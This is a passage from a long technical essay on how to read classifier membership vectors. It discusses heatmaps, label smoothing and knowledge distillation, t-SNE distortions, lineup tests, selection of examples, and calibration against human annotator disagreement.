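|---|---|---|---|
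| All are 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | One spike, at 0.6 |
| Half are 0.9, 0.1 and half are 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.47 | Spikes at 0.3 and 0.9 |
| 60% are 1, 0 and 40% are 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | Spikes at 0 and 1 |

The heatmap of averages is the same in all three cases. In the top row, the network's output is uncertain for every digit. In the bottom row, it is certain for every digit but differs from the label on 40% of them, so a reader who took the 0.4 as a sign of ambiguous digits would be wrong.

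A histogram of the individual values distinguishes them, as the last column shows. The entropy identity for ensembles also applies here, with inputs in place of networks. With more than two categories, a histogram of the entropies shows whether the network is unsure about individual inputs, and a heatmap with one row per input shows which categories it is unsure between. Even the top row does not prove ambiguity, since a high temperature could have spread out every vector.

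Plotting software can also average values by accident. If a panel 300 pixels wide shows the 1,496 photographs, each pixel covers about five of them, and blending neighbouring columns can turn a mixture of ones and zeros into an even grey. Sorting the inputs within each category by one of their values keeps the ones and zeros apart.

### Patterns that heatmaps reveal well

Averaging membership values over inputs is fine when the question is about categories rather than single inputs. Membership values are never negative, so an average is zero only if every value in it is zero. A column that is dark from top to bottom therefore represents a category that the model never uses for these inputs. If someone fits a latent class model with 17 classes and the model uses only 15, the two unused classes are easy to see as dark columns.

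Blocks are just as easy to see. ImageNet's duplicate categories "sunglass" and "sunglasses" should produce a two-by-two block of similar brightness if they are adjacent in the matrix. The block correctly shows that the network confuses the two categories, whether it splits its probabilities between them on each photograph or picks one of the names at random.

The picture can also show some effects of training. A category that was too common in training may appear as a bright column. Label smoothing can leave an even background that is visible on a logarithmic scale but hardly visible on a linear one. These patterns are good reasons to check the class frequencies and the training settings.

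### Poodles, a fish and a submarine

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about label smoothing from nearly the same plot. Müller and colleagues wanted to know why a teacher network trained with smoothing produced a worse student. They looked at the activations $x$ in the layer just before the raw scores. The final layer has a list of weights $w_k$ for each category, which they call its template, and the category's raw score is $z_k = x^\top w_k$. They chose three categories and projected the activations of images from them onto the plane through the three templates.

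This projection has a useful property. At temperature 1,

$$\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = z_i - z_j = x^\top(w_i - w_j)$$

and the direction $w_i - w_j$ runs parallel to the plane. An image's position in the plot therefore determines its odds among the three categories exactly. It leaves out the other 997 categories of ImageNet.

In one plot the categories were toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench, a kind of fish. Without smoothing, the images formed broad clusters, with a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so in principle one could measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay in an arc, all at about the same distance from the tench template. Müller and colleagues concluded that smoothing had virtually erased the information about how each image resembles other categories. Both networks had an accuracy of 80.9%, so comparing their test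 scores would not have revealed this difference.

A measurement on 600 training images of airplanes and dogs supported the conclusion. It estimated how much the gap between a network's raw scores for the two categories reveals about which image the network was given. The maximum is log 600, or 6.4 nats. Revealing only whether the image was an airplane or a dog would give log 2, or 0.69. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, and late in training it stayed slightly above log 2. The estimate is rough because it uses five randomly altered copies of each image and assumes a bell-shaped distribution.

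Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the plot with a different network and the same three categories. They found the same tight clusters, but focused on the distance between the two kinds of poodle, which smoothing had increased. They argued that a network has plenty of other evidence that a poodle is not a fish, so help is mostly useful for distinguishing similar breeds. They concluded that smoothing the teacher does not harm the student, and their students did slightly better with smoothed teachers. On a collection of bird photographs, a small student reached 78.4% accuracy with a smoothed teacher and 77.1% with an ordinary one, though the smoothed teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate.

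Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to reconcile the two accounts. They used miniature poodles, standard poodles and submarines, and plotted the students' activations as well as the teachers'. Smoothing tightened the teacher's clusters and also moved the two poodle clusters apart. A student trained at temperature 1 inherited the wider gap, but at temperature 3 the student's poodle clusters drifted back together. Chandrasegaran and colleagues concluded that smoothing the teacher helps at low temperatures and hurts at high ones. Their own results on ImageNet support this only in part:

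| Student network | Temperature | Accuracy with ordinary teacher | Accuracy with smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ResNet-18) | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Small (ResNet-18) | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| Larger (ResNet-50) | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| Larger (ResNet-50) | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |

The small student's results fit the theory, but the larger student did better with the smoothed teacher at temperature 3 as well. Temperature also can't explain all of Müller and colleagues' results. Their students trained on handwritten digits learned by matching raw scores, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. But their CIFAR-10 experiment used the smoothed teachers at temperature 1, and the students were still no better than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher.

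The drift was small. Chandrasegaran and colleagues measured how far ten kinds of dog and snake moved relative to similar and dissimilar categories when the temperature rose from 1 to 3. In 39 of 40 comparisons the similar categories came closer, but only by 0.3% to 4.6%.

Both later papers also plotted class averages. Shen and colleagues averaged the output vectors for each of 100 ImageNet categories and plotted the small probabilities separately, because they would be invisible beside the large ones. They inferred that smoothing softens the vectors but preserves the relations between categories. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged the output vectors for 1,300 images of standard poodles. The researchers inferred that the erasure was incomplete, because the two other poodle categories had visible probabilities while randomly chosen categories had almost no probability.

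These averages can't settle the dispute, because Müller and colleagues' claim was about differences between individual poodles. Suppose a smoothed network gave every standard poodle the same vector, with a slightly raised value for "miniature poodle". The average would still show a sensible relation between the breeds, but the vectors would no longer contain information about individual dogs.

Measurements within each category are more relevant. Shen and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between the images' probabilities and their class average. Smoothing reduced it by only 3%, from 0.3217 to 0.3106. But large probabilities dominate a squared distance, so a change from one in a million to one in a billion, the kind of difference that is supposed to help students, adds only about $10^{-12}$. Zhou and colleagues measured the variation in a network's internal features instead.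 Smoothing reduced it from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on new ones. When they trained a simple classifier on these features to label CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 74.6% with smoothing and 81.4% without.

The evidence therefore suggests that smoothing removes some, but not all, of the detail that distinguishes images of the same category, which is a weaker form of the original claim. Researchers still disagree about whether smoothing removes the relations between categories. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) presents a matrix of distances between class centres for a collection of clothing images, and concludes that ordinary smoothing eliminates those relations by placing all the classes at equal distances. That contradicts Shen and colleagues' interpretation of their averages, though the two papers used different images and measures.

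### Dots on a plane

Müller and colleagues' projection is linear, and it is clear what it leaves out. The popular method t-SNE is harder to interpret. It turns the distances $d_{ij}$ between inputs into weights that express how likely input $j$ is to be a neighbour of input $i$:

$$P_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The constant $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The method then places dots on a plane so that their neighbour weights match these as closely as possible.

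Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights and the plot stay the same. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to prove that a plot with two perfectly separated clusters can come from data in which the clusters are barely separated. A wide gap between 4s and 9s in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't measure how distinct they are.

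t-SNE can also hide unusual inputs. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudsters, Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while a standard linear projection kept most of them apart. A letter B among the digits might land in the middle of the 8s. Bergam and colleagues saw some of the same problems in their first experiments with UMAP, a similar method. Rerunning the program is not a sufficient check, because *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that the clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plot is extremely stable even though it fits noise.

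A plot can show a gap between two clusters even when many images lie between the categories. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch, 2022) compared two networks on images whose ambiguity was known. The images were generated circles and ellipses in red, green and blue, and 60% of them were blends of two colours or shapes. One network learned from one-hot labels and the other from the true proportions. In the t-SNE plots, the second network's features formed a connected region between circles and ellipses, while the first network's features split into more separate clusters, although the images were equally ambiguous for both. Comparing the outputs directly gave a clearer result than the plots, with a KL divergence from the true proportions of 0.41 for the network trained on one-hot labels and 0.04 for the other.

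A flat map of complex data must distort something. The method in *Supervised dimensionality reduction technique accounting for soft classes* (Mustatea, Aupetit and colleagues, 2022) uses the membership vectors to decide where. It tears the map between inputs with different memberships and tries to keep inputs with similar memberships together. This shows gradual transitions better when the memberships are right. But because the memberships helped to shape the map, a smooth transition on it is not independent evidence that they are right.

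### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues warn of apophenia, the habit of seeing patterns in random noise. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a remedy modelled on the police lineup. A viewer tries to pick out the real plot from among plots of data with no pattern.

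Suppose a heatmap suggests that a network's second choice for a 4 is usually "9". The null hypothesis is that the smaller numbers in each vector are randomly assigned to the other categories. To simulate this, an analyst can keep each vector's largest number in place and shuffle the other nine. Doing this to the whole matrix 19 times gives 19 null plots. The real heatmap is placed at random among them, and someone who has never seen it picks the plot that looks most different. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of picking the real one is 1 in 20, so a correct choice is significant at the 0.05 level.

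All 20 plots must go through the same steps. If the real rows are sorted by similarity, the shuffled rows must be re-sorted the same way, because sorting alone can create patterns. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) objects to plots that show the real data in a different colour, because the colour makes the data stand out even if their pattern doesn't.

The result is only as interesting as the null hypothesis, which *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) says one must specify in advance. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) gives the example of shuffling a set of values among the American states 24 times and adding the real map. This tests whether neighbouring states have related values, at a significance level of 1 in 25, or 0.04. Shuffling the true labels of the digits in the same way would be a poor test, because any network that recognises most 4s would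 produce a bright diagonal that the shuffled plots lack, and the viewer would pick out the real plot immediately.

Shuffling the nine smaller numbers is more informative, but it leaves the entropy of every vector unchanged. A correct choice therefore shows that the network's second choices follow a pattern, but it doesn't show that the vectors are spread out by the right amount or for the right reason. A network with its temperature set to 10 could pass easily even if every digit were clear. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) notes more generally that real data often have more structure than a simple null hypothesis allows, and that one dataset may need several lineups.

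More viewers make the test more sensitive. The p-value is the probability that at least as many viewers would choose the real plot by luck as actually did. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 10 of 68 viewers chose the real plot. If that lineup had the usual 20 plots and the viewers chose independently, luck would produce about 3.4 correct choices on average, and 10 or more only about once in 500 times. The result is therefore significant even though most viewers chose a different plot. The independence assumption is doubtful when everyone sees the same 20 plots, because one odd-looking null plot can attract many votes.

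A lineup isn't strictly necessary for checking a pattern as specific as "4s lean towards 9". One can calculate the average membership in "9" among the 4s and compare it with the same average in 999 shuffled matrices. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* describes experiments in which conventional tests were expected to do at least as well as viewers when the tests' assumptions held, but viewers did far better when the data violated them. Lineups are most useful for patterns that are hard to express as a single number, such as an unexpected group of confused categories.

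A viewer's failure to find the real plot is weaker evidence than success. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) cites research showing that the result also depends on the viewer's visual acuity and the plot's design. In a heatmap with 1,496 columns, a viewer could easily overlook 22 photographs of one person that all lean towards the same wrong name.

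## How much do selected examples prove?

A heatmap of a whole membership matrix can hide individual inputs, so many papers also print a few inputs beside their vectors and remark that the vectors look sensible. Sometimes these examples are the only evidence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced a method for explaining a model. A third relied on examples alone, although that share was falling, and 22% tested their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found tests on people in only 0.7% of 18,254 papers. However, it checked only the papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like this, so the true share is probably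 higher.

### Twenty faces and fifty volunteers

For DMUE, their facial-expression method, She and colleagues checked their examples more carefully than most. When a face is labelled "anger", the branch trained without "anger" assigns probabilities to the other expressions. A temperature then softens these probabilities, as in a softmax, before the main branch learns from them. At the default temperature of 1.2, probabilities of 0.70 for "disgust" and 0.30 for "fear" become 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature of 2, they would become 0.60 and 0.40.

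She and colleagues judged the temperature by its effect on the finished classifier's accuracy. They also relied partly on accuracy to judge whether the distributions should leave out the annotated expression. In an alternative version, the branches trained on all the expressions and the method averaged their predictions, so the distributions included the annotated expression. On AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, that version reached 60.03% accuracy, against 61.32% for the version that leaves the annotated expression out. Accuracy is a sensible criterion for a training aid, but the most accurate setting may not produce the distributions closest to human opinion.

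To check whether the distributions made sense, She and colleagues picked 20 images at random from the AffectNet and RAF-DB datasets and had 50 volunteers label them. They set the votes for each image's annotated expression to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and plotted the result beside the branch's distribution. They gave the KL divergence between the two "for reference" and judged the distributions "consistent with intuition", though they acknowledged differences in detail.

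Some adjustment to the votes was unavoidable, since the branch for "anger" cannot output "anger". But removing the votes for "anger" discards the evidence about whether the face was ambiguous. Suppose 40 volunteers say "anger", 6 say "disgust" and 4 say "fear". Without the votes for "anger", the shares are 0.6 for "disgust" and 0.4 for "fear". Votes of 5, 27 and 18 give the same shares, even though 45 of the 50 volunteers rejected the label. In the first case, only ten votes remain, so the 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15.

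The KL divergences are also hard to interpret without a benchmark. A natural one would be the divergence between the volunteers' votes and the distribution for a different face with the same label. People confuse some expressions more than others, and the volunteers in She et al.'s study disagreed most about faces labelled "fear", "disgust", "sad" or "anger". If a branch gave every "fear" face the same distribution, with most of the weight on "surprise", many of its results would look right even though they didn't depend on the individual face.

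The check therefore supports only the claim that, for ordinary faces from these two collections, the branches often pick out a plausible alternative expression. It doesn't show how ambiguous a face is or that the exact shares are right, and She and colleagues don't claim it does. They say the distribution is mainly meant to guide training, not to recover the exact label distribution, and they remove the branches before deployment.

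The evidence for the training benefit is much better. Adding the distributions to a plain network raised its accuracy on AffectNet from 58.85% to 61.76%. With 30% of the training images deliberately mislabeled, the full method scored 56.88% and the plain network 52.67%. However, the experiments with poor teachers showed that soft targets can improve a network without being accurate.

### The arithmetic of twenty examples

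Suppose all 20 faces had passed some definite test. If the method fails on a share $p$ of all images, the chance of 20 successes in a random sample is $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.14. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, or about 1,700 of RAF-DB's 12,271 training images. With two failures among the 20, the limit rises to 28%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 successes with no failures.

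This calculation is valid only if the examples were chosen at random. Suppose a model produces 10,000 vectors and only 5% of them look right. That still leaves 500 good ones, enough to fill 25 figures with 20 examples each. The chance of drawing 20 good ones at random would be about 1 in $10^{26}$. So the same figure can be strong evidence or practically none, depending on how its examples were chosen.

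This can happen without anyone cheating. A researcher might draw five random examples for a figure and draw again if they don't illustrate the method well. If 60% of the vectors look right, all five will look right in only about 8% of draws, but the chance of at least one perfect set within 20 draws is about 80%. The researcher may have had a reasonable excuse for rejecting each of the other sets, such as a blurred image or two faces that were too similar.

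Even a random sample can come from the wrong group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 digits are ambiguous and the network gives all of them spread-out vectors, but it does the same for 400 clear digits. Every digit in a random sample of the ambiguous ones will have a spread-out vector. But someone who concludes from a spread-out vector that a digit is ambiguous will be wrong four times out of five. To test whether spread-out vectors indicate ambiguity, the sample has to come from all the inputs with spread-out vectors, including the clear ones.

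### Stating the rule

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2017) include a typical figure in *Deep Learning from Noisy Image Labels with Quality Embedding*. Their network learns from images with unreliable labels and estimates the correct label for each. The figure shows 28 images with their original and estimated labels, and they comment that the network "successfully rectifies the wrong labels". They don't say how they chose these images from collections of about 105,000. If the network had corrected the labels of just 1% of the images, they would have had over 1,000 good examples to choose from. Their tests on separate, cleanly labelled photographs are more informative because the results don't depend on which images they printed.

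The classifier in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* (Sit, Keith and Bergen, 2024) compares an image with one training example from each class. It does this with 100 random sets of examples, and the share of predictions for each class forms a membership vector. For one misclassified coat, the predictions were split mostly between "coat" and "shirt". An appendix follows a stated rule for choosing images, showing results for the first five misclassified and the first five correctly classified test images in each of two collections, one of clothing and one of handwritten digits. For nine of the ten correctly classified images, all 100 predictions agreed.

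This rule prevents anyone from choosing attractive pictures, but the sample is still small. If we treat the ten correct images as a random sample, one exception in ten is compatible with a true exception rate of up to 39%. The rule also selects images by whether the classifier was right, so it isn't designed to show how often a spread-out vector belongs to an ambiguous image.

A rule for selecting examples proves much less if someone writes it after seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In its example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that she would also have been accepted as a man. The bank says it prefers explanations with few changes,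 so it should have given her the one about gender. The paper defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first by the provider's true criterion.

Hinns and colleagues show how a provider can hide a manipulated choice of explanation. In a set of five possible explanations, one that changes income and gender ranks first by the number of changes, while one that leaves gender alone ranks first by a standard measure of distance. A provider that wants to keep gender out of the explanation only has to announce distance as its criterion. Even auditors with full access to the procedure would often fail to notice, because valid explanations vary so much. Hinns and colleagues conclude that it is better to fix the procedure in advance than to look for manipulation later. Readers of a published figure have even less information than these auditors, because they see only the examples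 that someone kept.

Confidence intervals account for random variation but not for bias in how examples were selected. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tests whether language models invent justifications for another program's wrong decisions. It uses 20 wrong decisions per model, and the lowest rate it reports is 16 out of 20. A standard 95% interval for that result runs from 58% to 92%. However, the paper acknowledges that its logs do not describe the selection of the 20 cases in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking. It recommends at least 100 cases per model for any repetition.

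### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the problem begins before anyone selects examples, when researchers make claims too vague for any example to count against. They compare looking at pictures of a network's behaviour to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own expectations in an inkblot. A striking picture makes people feel they understand the network whether or not the picture is accurate, so Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

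They propose turning the intuition into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, preferably alongside a rival hypothesis that predicts a different result. They illustrate this by improving one claim in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. "We should find such neurons" is testable but weak, because finding them doesn't show that they matter. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall when someone disables neurons that respond to a particular feature, and compares that with the fall from disabling a pattern spread across many neurons.

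Claims about membership vectors can go through the same stages:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The vectors capture ambiguity. | Nothing in particular |
| Some digits with spread-out vectors are ambiguous. | Finding none at all |
| Most digits with an entropy above 0.6 nats divide human readers. | A random sample of such digits in which most do not |
| Readers' votes on a digit match its own vector better than the average vector for its class. | An equal or better match with the class average |

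The usual figure supports only the second claim, which is true of almost any network. The fourth claim includes a rival explanation, which the check on 20 faces lacked.

Leavitt and Morcos also recommend saying where an example lies in the overall distribution. If a paper shows a digit with an entropy of 0.80 nats, the paper should also report whether that entropy is typical or higher than that of 99% of the test set. This requires one extra number per picture.

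### The neuron that seemed to understand song titles

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that selecting the most extreme examples can be badly misleading, even though the rule is common and sounds objective. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, one from each neuron in its final layer. Researchers often look at the sentences that give a neuron the highest values to find out what it responds to.

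For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each set suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

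Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values for a random combination of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% |
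| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were far more common in the top sentences than in random sets, so they were real. But random combinations of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so a pattern doesn't show that a neuron has a special role. Across the study's four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons why a pattern in selected examples can be an illusion. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection of sentences also covers a different, small part of the language. And people are good at finding patterns. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others. Not every pattern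 is an illusion, however, because the study found some directions along which particular words become steadily more or less common in all four collections.

Selected examples are most likely to mislead readers of membership vectors when a category has no name, as with the computed classes in a latent class model. If someone names a class by looking at its ten strongest members, the name may fit only that dataset, or part of it, and not what the class means for other inputs. Two easy checks are to look at a second dataset and at members in the middle of the range.

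Random examples can also lead to unstable descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew five random sets of examples for one internal feature of a language model and obtained a different description from each, ranging from capitalised proper nouns at the beginning of a text to biographical information. One measure of a description's quality varied from −0.47 to 0.53 between draws. A single random draw prevents deliberate selection, but several are needed to see how much the conclusion depends on which examples were drawn.

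*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related problem that comes from searching many parts of a network. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in the fish that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights, and some of the model's internal values still correlate with whether a film review is positive. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated values will show such a correlation by chance, so a figure that includes only those 50 will look convincing.

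### What examples are good for

A single selected example still proves that something can happen, and sometimes that is the only question. If someone claims that a spread-out vector always means an ambiguous input, one cleanly printed B with its probabilities split between "8" and "3" refutes the claim. How long the critic searched for that B matters only when someone uses it to suggest how often the problem occurs.

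Many hypotheses come from examples. One group of researchers got the idea for their method partly from a single mislabelled picture of a crying baby, which suggested that a network's second choices might help with wrong labels. They then tested the idea properly by changing thousands of labels.

Researchers often stop before the second step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined papers that use saliency maps to study programs that learn to play video games. The maps colour the parts of the screen that most affect the program's choices. Of the 46 claims they found based on these maps, only three had additional experimental support. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps highlight a gap in the wall, which led to the popular claim that the program has learned to aim at gaps. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored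 the bricks, the highlighting did not move with the gap. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses about what a program might be doing, and experiments to test them.

Looking at individual inputs also helps find bugs. If half of the supposedly ambiguous digits are upside down, looking at ten of them will probably reveal it, but a summary such as mean entropy won't. Still, an odd-looking vector doesn't show where the fault is. Nauta and colleagues note that an unreasonable explanation can come from a mistake in the model or in the explanation method, and visual inspection can't determine which.

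### Blind matching

In a better design, the researchers choose examples by a written rule. For example, they could take all test digits whose vectors have an entropy above 0.5 nats and draw 100 at random, using a seed fixed before they looked at any examples. They should publish all 100. If the main figure has room for ten, they can print the first ten from the draw and add the five worst failures by some stated measure.

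Selected examples also need raters who don't know the right answer. Someone who sees a digit and its vector together can easily find a reason why they fit. Instead, a rater could see one vector and four images, only one of which produced it, and choose the image that fits best. Random guessing would give 25 correct answers in 100 trials on average, and 33 or more would be significant at the 0.05 level. If a rater gets 60 right and guesses whenever the answer isn't clear, they recognised the right image in about 47% of trials, since (60 − 25)/75 is about 0.47.

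The choice of decoys determines what the test can show. If the vector's largest entry is for "4" and the decoys are a 2, a 6 and an 8, anyone can find the right image without looking at the smaller entries, so all four images should have vectors whose largest entry is for "4". Decoys with equally spread-out vectors but a second-largest entry for a different digit, such as "7" or "6", test whether the vector indicates the right alternative. Clear 4s with nearly one-hot vectors test whether a spread-out vector goes with a digit that looks doubtful. For DMUE, all four faces would need the same annotated expression, so that a distribution typical of every "fear" face would not help the rater.

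Several raters should judge each trial, because people differ as much in this task as the BERT annotators did. Answers about the same images are not independent, so the unit of analysis has to be the image, not the answer.

Even a high score on blind matching would not test the size of the numbers in the vectors, since raters might do just as well if a higher temperature had softened every vector. Checking the sizes requires many people's labels for each image. But blind matching needs only a few raters and an afternoon, and a paper can print the trials that most raters get wrong as failures beside its successes.

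## How closely do membership vectors match human disagreement?

When many people have labelled the same images, researchers can compare a model's membership vector for each image with the distribution of human labels, entry by entry. A close match is evidence for the ambiguity claim, but how close it looks depends on the measure, the baseline, and the number of people who labelled each image.

### Measures of agreement

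Suppose 60 of 100 people call a blurred photograph a cat and the other 40 call it a dog. A model gives 0.6 to "cat" and nearly all of the remaining 0.4 to "truck". The two distributions have almost the same entropy, 0.67 nats for the people and 0.68 for the model. Comparing only the entropies would suggest that the model is as unsure as people are, even though nobody called the photograph a truck.

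Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, propose three ways to compare a model's vector $f(x)$ with the annotators' shares $\pi(x)$. One is the difference between their entropies. Another is whether the model ranks all the categories in the same order as the annotators do. The strictest is the total variation distance,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|f_k(x)-\pi_k(x)\right|$$

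which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table applies these measures to three possible vectors for the photograph, and adds the KL divergence of the annotators' shares from the model's vector.

| Model's numbers for cat, dog and truck | Entropy difference | Same order | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600, 0.001, 0.399 | 0.01 | No | 0.40 | 2.40 |
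| 0.950, 0.049, 0.001 | −0.47 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.700, 0.250, 0.050 | 0.07 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The model that assigns some probability to "truck" is the best of the three by entropy, but it is slightly worse than the overconfident model in the middle row by total variation and far worse by KL divergence. KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a label that people chose approaches zero.

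Total variation needs many votes per input, and Baan and colleagues had 100 per item. With a single vote, it equals 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen label. For a digit that divides readers 70 to 30, the correct vector of 0.7 and 0.3 then has an average distance of 0.42, while a one-hot vector for the majority label has an average distance of 0.30, so the overconfident vector scores better. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because its average is lowest at the true shares even with one vote per input.

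Researchers often rank all the inputs in a dataset by the model's entropy and by the annotators' entropy, then correlate the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. This measure ignores both the size of the entropies and the labels behind them, so a model could score 1 even if its second most likely label were always "truck", whatever labels the annotators chose.

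A milder version of this happens in practice. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small language models rate online posts for hate speech, violence and similar properties. Several people had already rated each post. All four models were less certain about posts the annotators disagreed on more. But when the models chose a rating that no annotator had given, the larger ones tended to be more confident than the smaller ones.

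### Calibration against the majority label

Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in groups of inputs with similar confidence, assumes one correct label per input.

Baan and colleagues show that this check fails when the "correct" label is a majority vote. Suppose 100 digits each divide readers 55 to 42 to 3, with "4" as the majority label, and a model reproduces those shares exactly. Its answer, "4", matches the majority every time, but its confidence is 55%, so its calibration error is 0.45. To reduce the error to zero, the model would have to give "4" a probability of 1, and its probabilities would no longer reflect the disagreement.

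They confirmed the problem on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. A hypothetical model that outputs the annotators' exact shares has a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model they trained on the original SNLI data, had an error of 0.14, and adjusting its temperature reduced this to 0.03. By this measure, the adjusted model scores far better than the hypothetical one that matches the annotators perfectly. However, its average total variation distance from the annotators' shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment left fewer very bad matches but also fewer nearly perfect ones, because one temperature softens every vector, including those that were already right.

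*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration error against a label drawn at random from the annotators' labels instead of the majority label. It repeats the draw 100 times and averages the results. In the 100-digit example, 55% of the draws would be "4", so the model that gives "4" a probability of 0.55 would have no error.

A simulation with three groups of points shows that fitting majority labels can make membership vectors match human disagreement less closely. Two groups have clear labels, while annotators split 70 to 30 on the third. The majority label in the third group is always the same, so a temperature chosen to fit majority labels makes the vectors sharper. This reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error against randomly drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

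On real data, adjusting the temperature to majority labels did reduce the error against randomly drawn labels, but it left much of it in place:

| Data and model | No adjustment | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Fitted to annotators' shares | Fitted to one random vote per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

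More flexible adjustments didn't help when they used majority labels. With a full matrix of weights instead of one temperature, the errors were 4.5% and 11.6%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of target matters more than the method. The remaining error also grew with the entropy of the annotators' labels, so it was largest on the inputs most likely to be called ambiguous. Tao and colleagues found similar results for images of skin disease, but they simulated the annotators for those images, and the simulated confusions depended only on the diagnosis, not the image.

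One random vote per input was enough because the method estimates a single number, the temperature, from more than a thousand inputs. Checking the vector for one photograph would take more than one vote on that photograph.

A low calibration error doesn't show that the vectors fit individual inputs, even when the error is measured against randomly drawn labels. For example, a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for every input can be perfectly calibrated.

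### A shuffled baseline and a noise floor

Like the KL divergences for the 20 faces, an average distance of 0.22 is hard to interpret without a benchmark. A researcher can get one by randomly shuffling the vectors among digits that share a majority label and recalculating the distance. If the average distance stays the same, the vectors match human opinion about the category but not about individual digits.

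The next table uses a hypothetical test set in which half of the 4s are clear to everyone and people split 60 to 40 between "4" and "9" on the other half. Each vector lists the number for "4" first.

| Vector for clear 4s | Vector for disputed 4s | Average total variation | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

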